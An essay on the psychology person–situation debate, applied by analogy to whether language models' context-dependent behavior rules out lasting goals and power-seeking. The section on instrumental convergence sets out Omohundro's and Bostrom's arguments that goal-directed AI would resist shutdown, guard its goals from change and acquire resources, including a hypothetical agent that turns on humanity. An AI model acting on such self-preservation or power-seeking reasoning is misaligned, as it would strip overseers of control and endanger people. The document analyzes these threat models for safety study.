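# The person–situation debate in psychology as an analogy for inconsistent language models

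## The debate about people and the argument about language models

The person–situation debate was a long dispute in psychology over whether people behave consistently enough to have traits such as honesty. A woman might refuse to copy from her neighbor in an exam and, in the same month, leave part of her income off a tax form. One observer may call her an honest person who had a lapse. Another may answer that exams and tax forms are different situations, and that calling her honest does little to predict what she will do in either. Psychologists argued over such cases from the late 1960s into the 1980s, and a similar question has since come up about language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text. A model may refuse to explain how to pick a lock when a user asks outright, but explain it in full in another conversation where the user has first mentioned that she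 is a locksmith. Some people fear language models less because of such shifts, since a system that changes with the conversation seems to have no settled aim. Others reply that people are changeable too and have still been dangerous.

### Terms

A trait, such as honesty or talkativeness, is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, and it differs between people. A situation is the circumstances in which someone acts: the place, the task, the other people there and what those people want. Psychologists sort situations into kinds, and would group an exam with another exam but not with filling in a tax form.

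Temporal stability is how far behavior stays the same when the same situation recurs, as when the woman keeps her eyes on her own paper in every exam she sits. Cross-situational consistency is how far individuals keep their rank order on a trait from one kind of situation to another, for instance whether those who cheat least in exams also cheat least on their taxes. The philosopher John Doris requires both in a "global character trait", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) illustrates his definition with temperance. A temperate person eats moderately each time she goes to a restaurant, and she is also moderate at home, in airports, and with drink and sex. People ordinarily seem to expect both, too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* notes that someone who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to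 her parents and teachers would not usually be considered honest.

Even without a general trait of honesty, a person might behave consistently within each area of life, such as being reliably honest at school and reliably dishonest about money. *The Adaptive Liar*, a study with participants in China, Colombia, Germany, Portugal and the United States, tested whether dishonesty varies in this way.

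Researchers usually express cross-situational consistency as a correlation, written r, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two measures go together. Zero means no linear relation. The formula is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ is person i's score in one situation, yᵢ is the same person's score in another, and the bars mark averages. Suppose that four people score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for honesty in an exam and 2, 1, 4 and 3 on their tax forms. The sum on top comes to 3 and the root below to 5, so r is 0.6. The order mostly holds, although neighbors have changed places. Now take one point off everybody's tax score: r is still 0.6, because a change that affects everyone equally leaves the order and the spacing as they were.

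Low consistency in this sense is therefore different from a change in behavior. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of David Funder's personality textbook (W. W. Norton), uses talkativeness as an example. Almost everybody talks more at a party than in line at a government office, yet the most talkative guest at the party will probably also be the most talkative person in the line. The psychologist William Fleeson sees less consistency in the evidence. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, he writes that the biggest talkers at a party are not likely to be the biggest talkers in a seminar. Much of the dispute between the two camps was about how well this ranking holds across situations. The woman with the tax form and the model with the lock each show a change in behavior, but cross-situational consistency is not defined for either one alone, because a researcher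 needs other people or other models for comparison to compute a correlation.

### The course of the debate

The early research was on children. In 1928 Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published studies of schoolchildren's conduct, and in 1929 Theodore Newcomb reported on 51 boys at a summer camp, using daily records of their outgoing and withdrawn behavior. The psychologist Walter Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, states the assumption behind such work: people who have more of a trait than others should also show more of it than others across many different kinds of situations. The correlations between behavior in different situations were low. Newcomb was shocked by his results and eventually became a social psychologist. Other researchers kept finding much the same for another fifty years.

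Mischel's 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, turned these disappointments into a crisis. He reported correlations that seldom rose above .30 or .40, and he blamed the field's assumptions as well as its methods. Mischel (2009) recalled that a short review, "Personality Unvanquished," dismissed the book on a back page of *Contemporary Psychology*, but that the debate had broken out within a year. Social psychologists began demonstrating how strongly circumstances affect behavior, and many leaned toward situationism, the view that situations explain behavior better than broad traits do. Personality psychologists mostly responded with aggregation, averaging many observations of each person before comparing people so that variation between occasions would cancel out.

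Mischel became known for a position he did not quite hold. A student once told him that a state licensing exam asked which psychologist does not believe in personality, and that the correct answer was Mischel. He was willing to accept this answer if "personality" meant describing people with broad adjectives without regard to the situation. But he said the main message of his 1968 book was that an account of personality has to include the situation.

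The dispute lasted more than two decades according to Funder's chapter, while Mischel places it in the 1970s and early 1980s. It ended in a synthesis. Fleeson argued in 2004 that both sides were right, because traits predict poorly what a person does at a given moment but predict very well how the person acts on average over weeks. Interactionism is a different compromise, which holds that behavior depends on how a particular person responds to particular situations. Interactionists look for an if–then profile, a stable pattern in how an individual's behavior varies from one kind of situation to another. If the woman is scrupulous in exams and careless with taxes year after year, that combination may itself be a fact about her character.

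### Language models and their contexts

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers first set the parameters by training the model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. They then train it on examples of good responses and on its own responses, making the kinds that human or automatic graders score well more likely. In ordinary use, the parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next.

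The context of a language model is everything it receives before it responds: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of any tools it has called. What training produces is a policy, a mapping from contexts to responses. If x is the context and y a response made up of the fragments y₁ to yₙ, the policy gives y the probability

π(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

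Every factor is conditional on the context. Developers score each response in its particular context, and training in its basic form has no separate reward for behaving alike in all contexts. Often a model has to behave differently in different contexts to score well. If it treated the locksmith and the anonymous stranger identically, it would do badly with one of them. Mischel made a similar point about people. He saw no theoretical reason to expect similar behavior in situations that mean different things to the person, and he said that a person who makes fine distinctions among situations should adapt better than one who does not.

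The terms from psychology carry over with some adjustment. A kind of context replaces a kind of situation, and temporal stability becomes consistency across repeated runs in the same context. A run is one complete trial of a model on a task, from a fresh start. A model can refuse on one run and comply on the next because the software usually draws each fragment at random according to its probability. Unlike psychologists observing children at a summer camp, researchers can repeat a context exactly, and the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts unless someone supplies it.

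Many worries about language models concern agents, which are language models that use tools to act over many steps, for example by running programs or sending messages. The result of each action goes back into the model's context. If an agent had a lasting goal, the goal would have to be stored somewhere. It could be in the parameters, which are the same in every conversation, or in text that passes from one context to the next, such as instructions or a file of notes.

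### Instrumental convergence

The fear that AI systems might seek power rests largely on an argument about means and ends. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) began with the example of a robot built to play chess. He argued that without special precautions, even this robot would resist being turned off, because it cannot play chess when it is off. He went on to argue that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

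In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He separates final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve something else. The thesis is that certain instrumental goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked calling these goals "drives". He observed that filing a tax return helps most people with most of what they want, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

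His case for self-preservation starts from an agent whose final goal extends into the future. In many scenarios, the agent can make that goal more likely to be achieved if it still exists later, so it has a reason to preserve itself now, even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to keep its goal from changing, because it is more likely to work for that goal later if it still has it. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources are likewise useful for a great many goals.

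An agent with a modest goal may still have reason to keep using resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as this didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. He also lists cases where an agent has less reason, or none, to seek more intelligence or resources. An agent with reliable advisers may need little intelligence of its own, one that can't expand easily may gain too little from expanding to justify the effort, and rivals may already hold everything within reach.

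The argument from instability depends on the premise about time. Bostrom's condition is that the goal be about some future state of affairs, which is separate from how long the agent keeps the goal. A system might in principle aim at a distant outcome for one conversation and then never again. Bostrom also allows that an agent with a constant goal can change how it acts. He describes one that wants only to calculate decimals of pi and that cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more decimals. Once destroying humanity would yield more, its conduct changes at once.

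### The argument from instability and the reply

The argument from instability runs as follows.

1. A language model's behavior varies with its context.
2. Therefore no lasting goal drives that behavior.
3. Power-seeking requires a lasting goal.
4. Therefore language models are less likely to seek power, and the danger from them is smaller.

The second line follows from the first only on the unstated assumption that a lasting goal would produce similar behavior across contexts. The third line is appealing because gaining power takes many actions, probably spread over many conversations and many copies of a model. If each context calls up a different inclination, these separate efforts will not build on one another. The conclusion is comparative, and it concerns danger from a model's own pursuit of power. Someone who accepts it can still worry that a model will do harm by mistake or because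 a user asked for it.

The reply from the human case is shorter.

1. People's behavior also varies with the situation.
2. People have been dangerous all the same.
3. Therefore variable behavior does not, by itself, make an agent less dangerous.

One can develop the reply in two ways. Perhaps people whose behavior varies between situations still have lasting goals, which would make variable behavior poor evidence that a goal is absent. Or people may do great harm without any lasting goal of their own, for instance under orders, so that the danger never depended on one. A defender of the argument from instability can accept both points about people but deny that they apply to language models, since a person has one body and a continuous memory and a language model has neither.

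Different kinds of study bear on these claims. Correlational studies compare the same people in different situations to show how much their behavior varies. The equivalent for models is to give a model the same task in many contexts and over many runs. Whether variation rules out a lasting goal is harder to settle, but observing the same individual repeatedly helps, because it can separate random variation from a stable if–then profile, which may reflect a steady goal. Experiments on obedience and helping test whether ordinary people will do harm, or let it happen, when only the situation has changed, so they bear on whether serious harm requires a lasting goal. Records of violence show that people were dangerous, and can also show whether a few persistent offenders or many ordinary people did most of the damage. The nearest equivalent for models is the record of what agents have done with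 tools, in tests and in use, including whether any of them sought power and in which contexts.

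## Correlational studies of consistency in people

### Honesty tests on schoolchildren

Hartshorne and May wanted to know whether a child who cheats in one situation will also cheat in another. For *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they tested more than 10,000 American schoolchildren in situations where they could cheat, lie or steal with apparently no risk of getting caught.

In one classroom test, the children answered a list of questions and handed in their papers. The researchers secretly copied the answers, returned the papers with a key for the children to mark their own work, and then checked the papers against the copies to see who had changed answers. In another test, the children had to write numbers inside small circles with their eyes shut. Hardly anyone can do this well, so a very good score was evidence of peeking. Other tests took place at home, at parties and in athletic contests,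 where the children reported their own results. To test for stealing, the researchers handed out puzzle boxes with coins inside and kept a secret record of which child had which box. To test for lying, they asked children whether they had cheated earlier.

How many children cheated depended heavily on how closely teachers watched them. Time's *Cheater Children* reported that May told a meeting in Washington about his tests on 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. Three percent cheated even when teachers watched so closely that copying was nearly impossible. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheaters began passing notes. But the same children could have cheated most in both conditions.

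More surprisingly, Hartshorne and May found that a child's rank on one test only weakly predicted the child's rank on another. The average correlation between two different tests was about .2. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of .2 means that 60 percent of those who cheated on the first also cheat on the second, compared with 40 percent of those who were honest on the first. A teacher who knew that a girl had altered her answers would have had only slightly more reason to expect her to steal a coin. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a set of habits that children learn in particular circumstances, rather than a single inner quality.

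The low correlations could also be partly due to chance, because each test recorded what a child did on one occasion. Her behavior could depend on whether she happened to know the answers or how much she cared about the result that day. Such chance factors lower the correlation between tests even when children's underlying honesty doesn't change. Much of the later debate was about how far these factors explain the low correlations.

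A recent study, Keller and Kiss's *Who Cheats?* (2024), has the same difficulty. It tested adolescents in Hungary in two waves and found that surprisingly few cheated both times. It also found no consistent relation between the pupils' backgrounds and their cheating. How strongly the small number of repeat cheaters counts against a trait of honesty depends on how common cheating is. If a fifth of pupils cheat on each occasion and the two occasions are unrelated, 4 percent will cheat twice. At r = .2 the figure is about 7 percent, and at r = .5 it is 12 percent. A small group of repeat cheaters is therefore compatible with a moderate correlation.

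Correlations were even weaker in Newcomb's summer camp study than in the honesty tests. His questions covered 21 situations and included how much of the time a boy talked at the table or played alone. Mischel gives the average correlation across situations as about .14, and the most common value was zero.

### Mischel's review of the evidence

Mischel encountered low correlations in practical work before he wrote about them. He consulted on the selection of the first Peace Corps volunteers during the Kennedy administration, and later recalled that his team's efforts to predict the volunteers' behavior had results much like those of the growing number of published studies. He had already spent a year trying to make sense of those studies and had then tried hard to forget them. He spent most of the next seven years at Stanford writing *Personality and Assessment*.

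The book brought together two easily confused bodies of evidence. Studies like Hartshorne and May's compare behavior in one situation with behavior in another, while other studies compare a person's answers on a personality questionnaire with something the person does. Mischel's best-known phrase, the "personality coefficient", belongs to the second group. *Persons, behaviors and situations* (Funder, 2009) reproduces the passage in which Mischel applied the phrase to the correlation of .20 to .30 that researchers kept finding between almost any questionnaire score and almost any measure that was not another questionnaire. The psychologist Richard Nisbett raised the supposed ceiling on the correlation to .40 in 1980.

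Mischel's claim covers only measures other than questionnaires. He acknowledged that two questionnaires often correlate much more highly, but the same person fills in both, and someone who likes to look responsible can choose the responsible answer on both. Funder, who defends traits, regards this objection to questionnaires as the most powerful part of Mischel's critique. Personality research had relied overwhelmingly on questionnaires, so Mischel had little direct evidence on behavior to test his own claim.

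In his textbook chapter for W. W. Norton, Funder presents the situationist argument as a test of usefulness, in which knowing someone's score on a trait should let you predict what that person will do. Researchers often square a correlation to get the share of variance that one measure accounts for, so a correlation of .30 accounts for 9 percent. The other 91 percent cannot all be credited to the situation, because it also includes other traits, measurement error and chance.

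In 1982, Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin proposed a more concrete way to interpret a correlation. Suppose people are split into upper and lower halves on a trait, and again on a behavior, and someone's half on the trait is used to guess their half on the behavior. With no correlation, the guess will be right 50 percent of the time. With a correlation of r, it will be right 50 + 50r percent of the time, so r = .30 gives 65 percent and r = .40 gives 70 percent. That accuracy would disappoint an employer choosing one candidate but would be useful to an insurer with a million customers.

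Mischel concluded from such figures that "the concept of personality traits as broad dispositions is thus untenable", with the possible exception of intelligence. He objected to the breadth of these traits, and near the end of the book he called global traits "excessively crude, gross units" for describing the fine distinctions that people constantly make between situations. He did not conclude that individuals are all alike, that a person's behavior is random, or that the situation alone explains it. Low correlations between situations would not have supported any of those claims.

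Dividing a broad trait into narrower ones makes prediction more accurate, but it also brings the description closer to a restatement of what an observer has already seen. Funder gives the example of a woman called Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home. She would have two narrow traits, and more if she gives way to her husband about dinner but not about money. Saying that Mary dominates meetings because she tends to dominate meetings explains little. Funder counts it as an advantage of broad traits that predictions based on them can be wrong about situations nobody has observed yet.

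People who score high on Honesty-Humility, a scale in the HEXACO personality inventory, cheat less in experiments. Because earlier estimates of this link were imprecise, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalyzed 16 studies of dishonest behavior and examined whether any other basic trait improves the prediction. Markowitz (2021) gave 114 participants a chance to cheat for gain under conditions that either encouraged or discouraged cheating. Both the condition and personality predicted who cheated, but the effect of personality varied by condition. Data that many laboratories collected from a separate sample of 5,757 people supported the result. A single correlation between a trait and cheating is thus an average over situations in which the relation may be stronger or weaker.

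### Averages over many occasions

Personality psychologists had a statistical reply to Mischel. In *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), Seymour Epstein argued that researchers had been judging personality from single observations, which depend too much on chance, much like judging a student's knowledge of French from one question. He had students keep daily records of their feelings and behavior for about a month and then compared odd-numbered days with even-numbered ones. The correlation between one day and another was usually below .30. When he averaged about 14 days in each group, the correlations often exceeded .80.

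A simple model shows why averaging has this effect. Suppose that a person's score on any one occasion is the sum of a steady part, which differs between people, and an accidental part, which is new on each occasion. Scale the scores so that their total variance is 1. If single occasions correlate at r, the steady part must have variance r, because it is all that two occasions share, and the accidental part has variance 1 − r. Averaging over k occasions leaves the steady part as it was but divides the variance of the accidental part by k. The correlation between two such averages is the variance they share divided by their total variance:

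r_k = r / [r + (1 − r)/k] = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 for use with mental tests. With r = .20 and k = 10, it gives 2/2.8, so the averages correlate at .71. For Hartshorne and May's result, this implies that children's averages over ten honesty tests would correlate quite strongly with their averages over ten other tests of the same general kind.

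So far the calculation favors traits. But often the thing to be predicted is one act, such as whether a bookkeeper will take money this Friday, and averaging past behavior does nothing to remove the accidents of Friday. In the same model, the correlation between an average of k occasions and one further act is

r / √[r + (1 − r)/k]

As k grows, the second term under the root approaches zero, so the expression approaches r / √r, or √r. When r = .20, this limit is about .45.

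| Occasions averaged (k) | Correlation with another average of k occasions | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 10 | .71 | .38 |
| 30 | .88 | .42 |
| no limit | 1.00 | .45 |

Even an observer who knew the bookkeeper's long-run average exactly could predict her next act with a correlation of only .45. On Rosenthal and Rubin's interpretation, the observer would guess the correct half of the scale about 72 percent of the time. Epstein's high correlations and Mischel's low ones are compatible because Epstein's describe averages over many acts and Mischel's describe single acts. The average matters when a person's harm adds up over many small acts, but when one act can do all the damage, even knowing the average exactly leaves considerable uncertainty about whether the person will commit it.

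The model also assumes that all occasions are interchangeable. Epstein studied the same students on successive days, which shared many of the same classrooms, roommates and meals. His averages might have been stable because the students' circumstances were stable. He therefore had good evidence of temporal stability but weaker evidence of cross-situational consistency.

Mischel and Philip Peake designed a study that could separate the two. They observed 63 students at Carleton College in Minnesota and published the results in 1982. To make sure the behaviors meant something to the participants, they asked undergraduates at the college which acts counted as conscientious and where they occurred. They ended up with 19 kinds of behavior in classrooms, dormitories, the library and elsewhere, and observed them repeatedly over a semester.

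When Mischel and Peake compared the same kind of behavior at different times, the average correlation was .29 for single observations and .65 for averaged observations. When they compared different kinds of behavior, averaging raised the correlation only from .08 to .13. Dividing .13 by .65 gives .20, an estimate of what this second correlation would have been with unlimited observation. So even if they had removed all day-to-day chance variation, students who were conscientious in one respect would have been only slightly more likely than others to be conscientious in another.

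Both sides could find support in these results. For 19 behaviors that correlate at .13, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of about .74 between a student's average across those behaviors and the same student's average across 19 similar ones. Some students were therefore more conscientious overall than others. A defender of traits could also object that keeping good notes and keeping a tidy room may not belong to the same trait. That objection has some force, but the list came from students, who considered all of these behaviors signs of conscientiousness.

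The study also suggested why people believe in broad traits. Mischel reports that the students' opinions of their own consistency were strongly related to how stable they were within similar situations, and unrelated to how much they varied from one kind of situation to another. For example, a student who is early for class every week may consider himself punctual even if he returns every library book late. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, accepted the broad pattern of high temporal stability and low cross-situational consistency as Mischel's view of the evidence, but thought there had been too little research on cross-situational consistency, particularly in natural settings.

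Mischel also objected that averaging across situations discards any stable pattern in how a person's behavior differs from one situation to another. A correlation between two averages cannot show whether such patterns exist.

### Situations on the same scale

The situationists based their case partly on the contrast between traits, which had correlations of .30 or .40 with behavior, and social psychology experiments, in which a change of circumstances seemed to transform what people did. But personality psychologists reported correlations, while experimenters reported averages for each condition and a test of whether the difference could be due to chance. With enough participants, a small difference can easily pass such a test.

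Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted some famous experiments to correlations. For an experiment with two conditions, the formula is

r = √[t² / (t² + df)]

where t is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, and df, the degrees of freedom, is the number of participants minus two. With 40 participants and t = 2.7, for example, r is about .40. Funder and Ozer's sample included Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks, and John Darley and Daniel Batson's study of whether seminary students in a hurry would stop to help a stranger. The situational effects came out at roughly .35 to .45. These were among the most celebrated demonstrations that situations control behavior, and on this scale they were about as strong as the correlations that had supposedly discredited traits.

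Famous experiments probably have larger effects than ordinary ones, since a dramatic result helps make an experiment famous. F. D. Richard, Charles Bond and Juli Stokes-Zoota (2003) gathered summaries of about 25,000 studies from a century of social psychology. The average effect was r = .21, with considerable variation between studies, so a trait correlation of .30 is above average. The average across all research, published and unpublished, may well be lower than .21, because journals tend to prefer positive results.

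This comparison is limited because the size of a situational effect depends on how far apart the experimenter sets the conditions. Comparing a polite request with a slightly firmer one will produce a smaller effect than comparing it with a threat. A trait correlation similarly depends on how much the participants differ, and a sample of college students leaves out many of the people at the extremes. Funder and Ozer's figures refute the claim that trait effects are trivial beside situational ones, but they can't settle whether persons or situations matter more in general. That question probably has no answer.

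If ten independent causes contribute equally to an act, each accounts for a tenth of the variance and so correlates with the act at about .32, the square root of one tenth. Funder cites work by Stephan Ahadi and Ed Diener for the general point that correlations of .30 to .40 are about the maximum one can expect if behavior has several causes. On this view, the old ceiling came from the number of influences on behavior.

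Funder also argues from ordinary experience. Many textbooks teach that people habitually underestimate how much situations affect behavior. If so, parents and governments should often be astonished at how easily a small change in circumstances improves behavior. More often, they are surprised by how little a large and expensive effort achieves. This is only an impression, but it is a fair warning against treating the best experiments as typical of how circumstances affect behavior.

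### Traits and life outcomes

Predicting outcomes that are not themselves questionnaire answers is the clearest way to avoid Mischel's complaint about questionnaires. In *The Power of Personality* (2007), Brent Roberts and colleagues reviewed studies that had measured people's traits and then followed those people for years. Traits predicted who died earlier, who divorced and who reached higher-status occupations. The effects were about as strong as those of social class and intelligence.

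Some of the correlations were still very small, and those for mortality were below .10. In a passage quoted on the economics blog Econlib, Roberts and colleagues defended them by comparison with medicine. They noted that the effects of taking aspirin for heart disease or chemotherapy for breast cancer amount to correlations of .02 or .03. The blogger says a cynic could conclude instead that medicine is as useless as personality, though he doubts that one should.

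A simple calculation supports Roberts and colleagues here, at least when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of people have a heart attack in some period and that a trait correlates with heart attacks at .03. If the population is split into a high half and a low half on the trait, about 1.3 percent of the high half and 0.7 percent of the low half will have a heart attack, so the risk is nearly twice as high in the high half. The correlation is tiny because almost everyone in both halves avoids a heart attack. Serious violence is also rare, so a trait that has a near-zero correlation with it could still make a large difference to the risk.

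A trait can predict single acts weakly and still be useful for predicting life outcomes, because an outcome such as an occupation or a divorce usually results from a great many acts. If conscientious people are only slightly more likely than others to take their medicine on a given day, the difference can still accumulate over forty years. This is the Spearman–Brown argument again, except that the outcome already reflects the combined acts, so researchers don't need to record them each day.

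In the Life Outcomes of Personality Replication Project, Christopher Soto (2019) checked whether such results hold up by repeating tests of 78 published links between traits and outcomes. He used large samples and registered his plans in advance. About 87 percent of the attempts found a statistically significant link in the expected direction, and the new effects were typically about 77 percent as strong as the original ones. These results are good compared with those of many replication projects in psychology. However, participants mostly reported both their traits and their outcomes themselves, so the outcome data were less independent of questionnaires than death certificates are. Funder had warned in 2009 that psychologists were inviting "a second Mischel" by going back to cheap questionnaires.

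### What a correlation between individuals measures

The findings so far concern groups. In *The Measurement of Individual Consistency*, Asendorpf (1990) considers it a common mistake among psychologists to infer from a low group correlation, such as .2 between honesty in two situations, that people are inconsistent or that a particular person is. He proposed a coefficient for each individual whose average over the group equals the ordinary correlation.

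One measure with this property is simple to calculate. Convert each person's two scores to standard units, which give the distance from the group's average in standard deviations. Then take

cᵢ = 1 − (zₓᵢ − zᵧᵢ)² / 2

where zₓᵢ and zᵧᵢ are person i's two standardized scores. A person whose position is identical in both situations gets 1, and the value falls as the two positions move apart. Suppose that four people score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for honesty in exams, and the same four people, in the same order, score 3, 1, 2 and 4 on their taxes. The correlation is .4. The individual values are −.6, .6, .6 and 1, and their average is .4 as it should be. The last person is the most honest of the four both times, while the first rises from the bottom to second place. A moderate correlation in a large group could likewise come from everyone being moderately consistent, or from a steady minority among people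 who change a great deal. With two observations per person, a researcher can't tell lasting steadiness from luck.

A correlation between individuals also depends on how much they differ. Nearly everybody wants to stay alive, and keeps wanting to for decades. Because people differ so little in this, a psychologist who ranked them by how carefully they avoid death on the road, and again by how carefully they avoid it in the hospital, might find a correlation near zero between the two rankings. It would be absurd to conclude from this that they had no lasting wish to live.

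This affects one step in the argument from instability, the inference from variable behavior to the absence of a lasting goal. Low correlations between people are weak evidence for that step, since a goal that everyone shares will not show up in them. High correlations would also be weak evidence of a goal. Funder and Randall Colvin reported in 1991 that some behaviors, such as how loudly people speak or how much they gesture, tend to be more consistent across situations than behavior with a purpose, such as trying to impress somebody. A man who wants to impress people will probably be modest with one person and boastful with another, because different things impress them.

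## Repeated observation and the interactionist synthesis

A man who boasts to one person and is modest with another may be following a pattern, or he may have been in different moods on the two days. Researchers who followed the same people for weeks could distinguish these explanations by checking whether each person's changes in behavior recurred.

Diener and Larsen collected reports of feelings on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions in the lives of 42 people, about 84 for each. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but averages were stable over time and consistent across situations. People who were more consistent across one pair of situations also tended to be more consistent across other pairs. Consistency may therefore be partly a characteristic of the person, in which case no single measure of consistency would describe everyone.

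### The summer-camp study

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright (1994) looked for repeated patterns among children at a residential summer camp. Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children* describes the campers as children with emotional disturbances. According to Mischel and Shoda's *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), observers unobtrusively followed the children, aged 7 to 13, over six weeks, for an average of 167 hours each.

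Earlier researchers had usually sorted situations by place and activity, such as woodworking or the dining hall. Even a stable pattern tied to woodworking would be of little use outside the workshop. Shoda and his colleagues wanted features that turn up in many places, so they first asked children and staff to tell them everything about particular campers. The children and staff often specified, without being prompted, when a camper behaved a certain way, such as when someone teased him about his glasses. These conditions differed mainly in whether the encounter was pleasant and whether the other person was a child or an adult. The researchers settled on five situations. The three unpleasant ones were being teased, provoked or threatened by another child, being warned by an adult, and being given a time-out by an adult. The two pleasant ones were being approached in a friendly way by another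 child and being praised by an adult.

Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, so this tendency doesn't distinguish one child from another. The researchers removed it by standardizing each child's behavior in each situation relative to all the children in that situation. The five standard scores make up the child's if–then profile. To measure how stable the profile was, the researchers divided the child's encounters into two sets, computed a profile from each, and correlated the two. If children differed only in their general level of aggressiveness, the remaining ups and downs would be random and these correlations would average zero.

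The average correlation was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. If a profile consists of a steady part and an accidental part, a correlation of .47 means that roughly half of the variation in a typical profile recurred. For verbal aggression, the correlation was .48 when the researchers used only the three unpleasant situations, so the children's aggression did not depend only on whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant. For whining and prosocial talk, the researchers found no reliable pattern within the unpleasant situations.

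Five situations provide little evidence about any one child. Mischel and Shoda report a stability of .49 for one of the two children they use as illustrations, but chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in five. The case for if–then profiles depends on the average stability across the whole group.

Children with emotional disturbances might also have unusually marked profiles. Mischel and Shoda looked for profiles in a more ordinary group by reanalyzing the Carleton College data on conscientiousness. Average profile stability was near .5 among students who considered themselves consistent and negligible among the rest.

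This example of two invented children shows how much information averaging can lose. The numbers are their standard scores for verbal aggression in the first and second halves of a summer.

| Situation | Anna, first half | Anna, second half | Ben, first half | Ben, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult warns | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Adult imposes time-out | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Child teases | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
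| Adult praises | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Child makes friendly contact | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both children are half a standard deviation more aggressive than the average camper, so a counselor who knew only their averages would treat them alike. But Anna lashes out at adults who correct her, and Ben at children who try to befriend him. Each child's profiles from the first and second halves correlate at .90, while Anna's profile correlates with Ben's at −1. The two real children in Mischel and Shoda's illustration differed in much the same way. One was more than two standard deviations above the norm for aggression after a warning from an adult, and below the norm when another child approached in a friendly way. The other was most aggressive after a friendly approach from another child, and not especially aggressive after a warning.

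### Mischel and Shoda's model

To explain such profiles, Mischel and Shoda described personality as a network of five kinds of mental unit: encodings (the categories a person uses for events, other people and herself), expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and the skills and plans she can use to act. Their example is someone waiting for medical test results.

1. She looks for certain features of the situation and fixes on them.
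2. She encodes what she notices as a threat to her health.
3. The encoding makes her anxious, and the anxiety sends her back to look for more signs, which renews the sense of threat. She also comes to believe that she can't control the outcome, and expects the worst.
4. Anxiety and bad expectations activate defensive plans, and she acts on them as far as her abilities allow.
5. What she does changes the situation she is in, and the process continues from there.

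People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how strongly the units activate or inhibit one another. Mischel and Shoda assume that this organization is stable unless the person learns something new, develops or undergoes a biochemical change. The set of active units changes from moment to moment.

A miniature version with a single layer of connections shows how a fixed network produces changing behavior. Let f₁ be 1 when other people are ignoring someone and 0 otherwise, and let f₂ be 1 when they are telling her about their private lives. Her irritation is

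b = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ belong to the person. One woman hates being ignored and enjoys confidences, so her weights are 1 and −1. A man who likes to be left alone has −1 and 1. In a silent waiting room, b is 1 for her and −1 for him, and on a chatty train the values are reversed. If they spend equal time in both places, their average irritation is the same. Neither person's weights have changed at any point.

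Mischel and Shoda also ran a computer simulation of a larger network, with 100 imaginary individuals in 15 situations. The individuals differed only in their connections and in how strongly features of the situations activated their units. Profile stability averaged .66 and exceeded .20 for 90 of the individuals. That average depends on how much randomness the modelers put in, so it can't be used as an estimate for real people. Some individuals scored higher than others on average across all the situations, although the program contained no unit for a general disposition. A broad trait, in the sense of a stable average, could therefore be a by-product of many specific connections.

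The model applies to people who are especially quick to expect rejection. Such a man may be exceptionally attentive to a woman he has just met. Once they are a couple, he may see her talking to someone else, conclude that she doesn't love him, and become controlling or violent. When she is about to leave, he is tender again. Mischel and Shoda consider both sides of him equally genuine and suggest that both may serve the same goal. They add that he partly creates his own situations by choosing partners he thinks will need him and then driving them toward the rejection he fears. Knowing only how kind he is on average would give little warning of the danger to his partner.

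In Mischel and Shoda's model, the argument from instability fails at its second line, because a change of situation changes behavior even if the whole network, including its goals, stays the same. Stable profiles also limit how high cross-situational consistency can be. Anna and Ben switch ranks between a warning and a friendly approach, and the more regularly children do this, the lower the correlation across situations must be. Mischel and Shoda include psychotic delusions and manic-depressive conditions among the cases where behavior may vary little across situations.

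But a stable profile does not establish that a person has a goal. Anna may snap at counselors out of habit, without hoping to gain anything. To show that she wants them to leave her alone, an observer would need more evidence, for example that she finds another way to get rid of them when snapping doesn't work. The model is also so general that a researcher with enough units and connections can fit a network to almost any profile after the fact. Mischel and Shoda therefore ask researchers to work out, for each area of life, which beliefs, feelings and goals matter and how they are connected. Without that work, a network could not predict a profile that nobody has observed yet.

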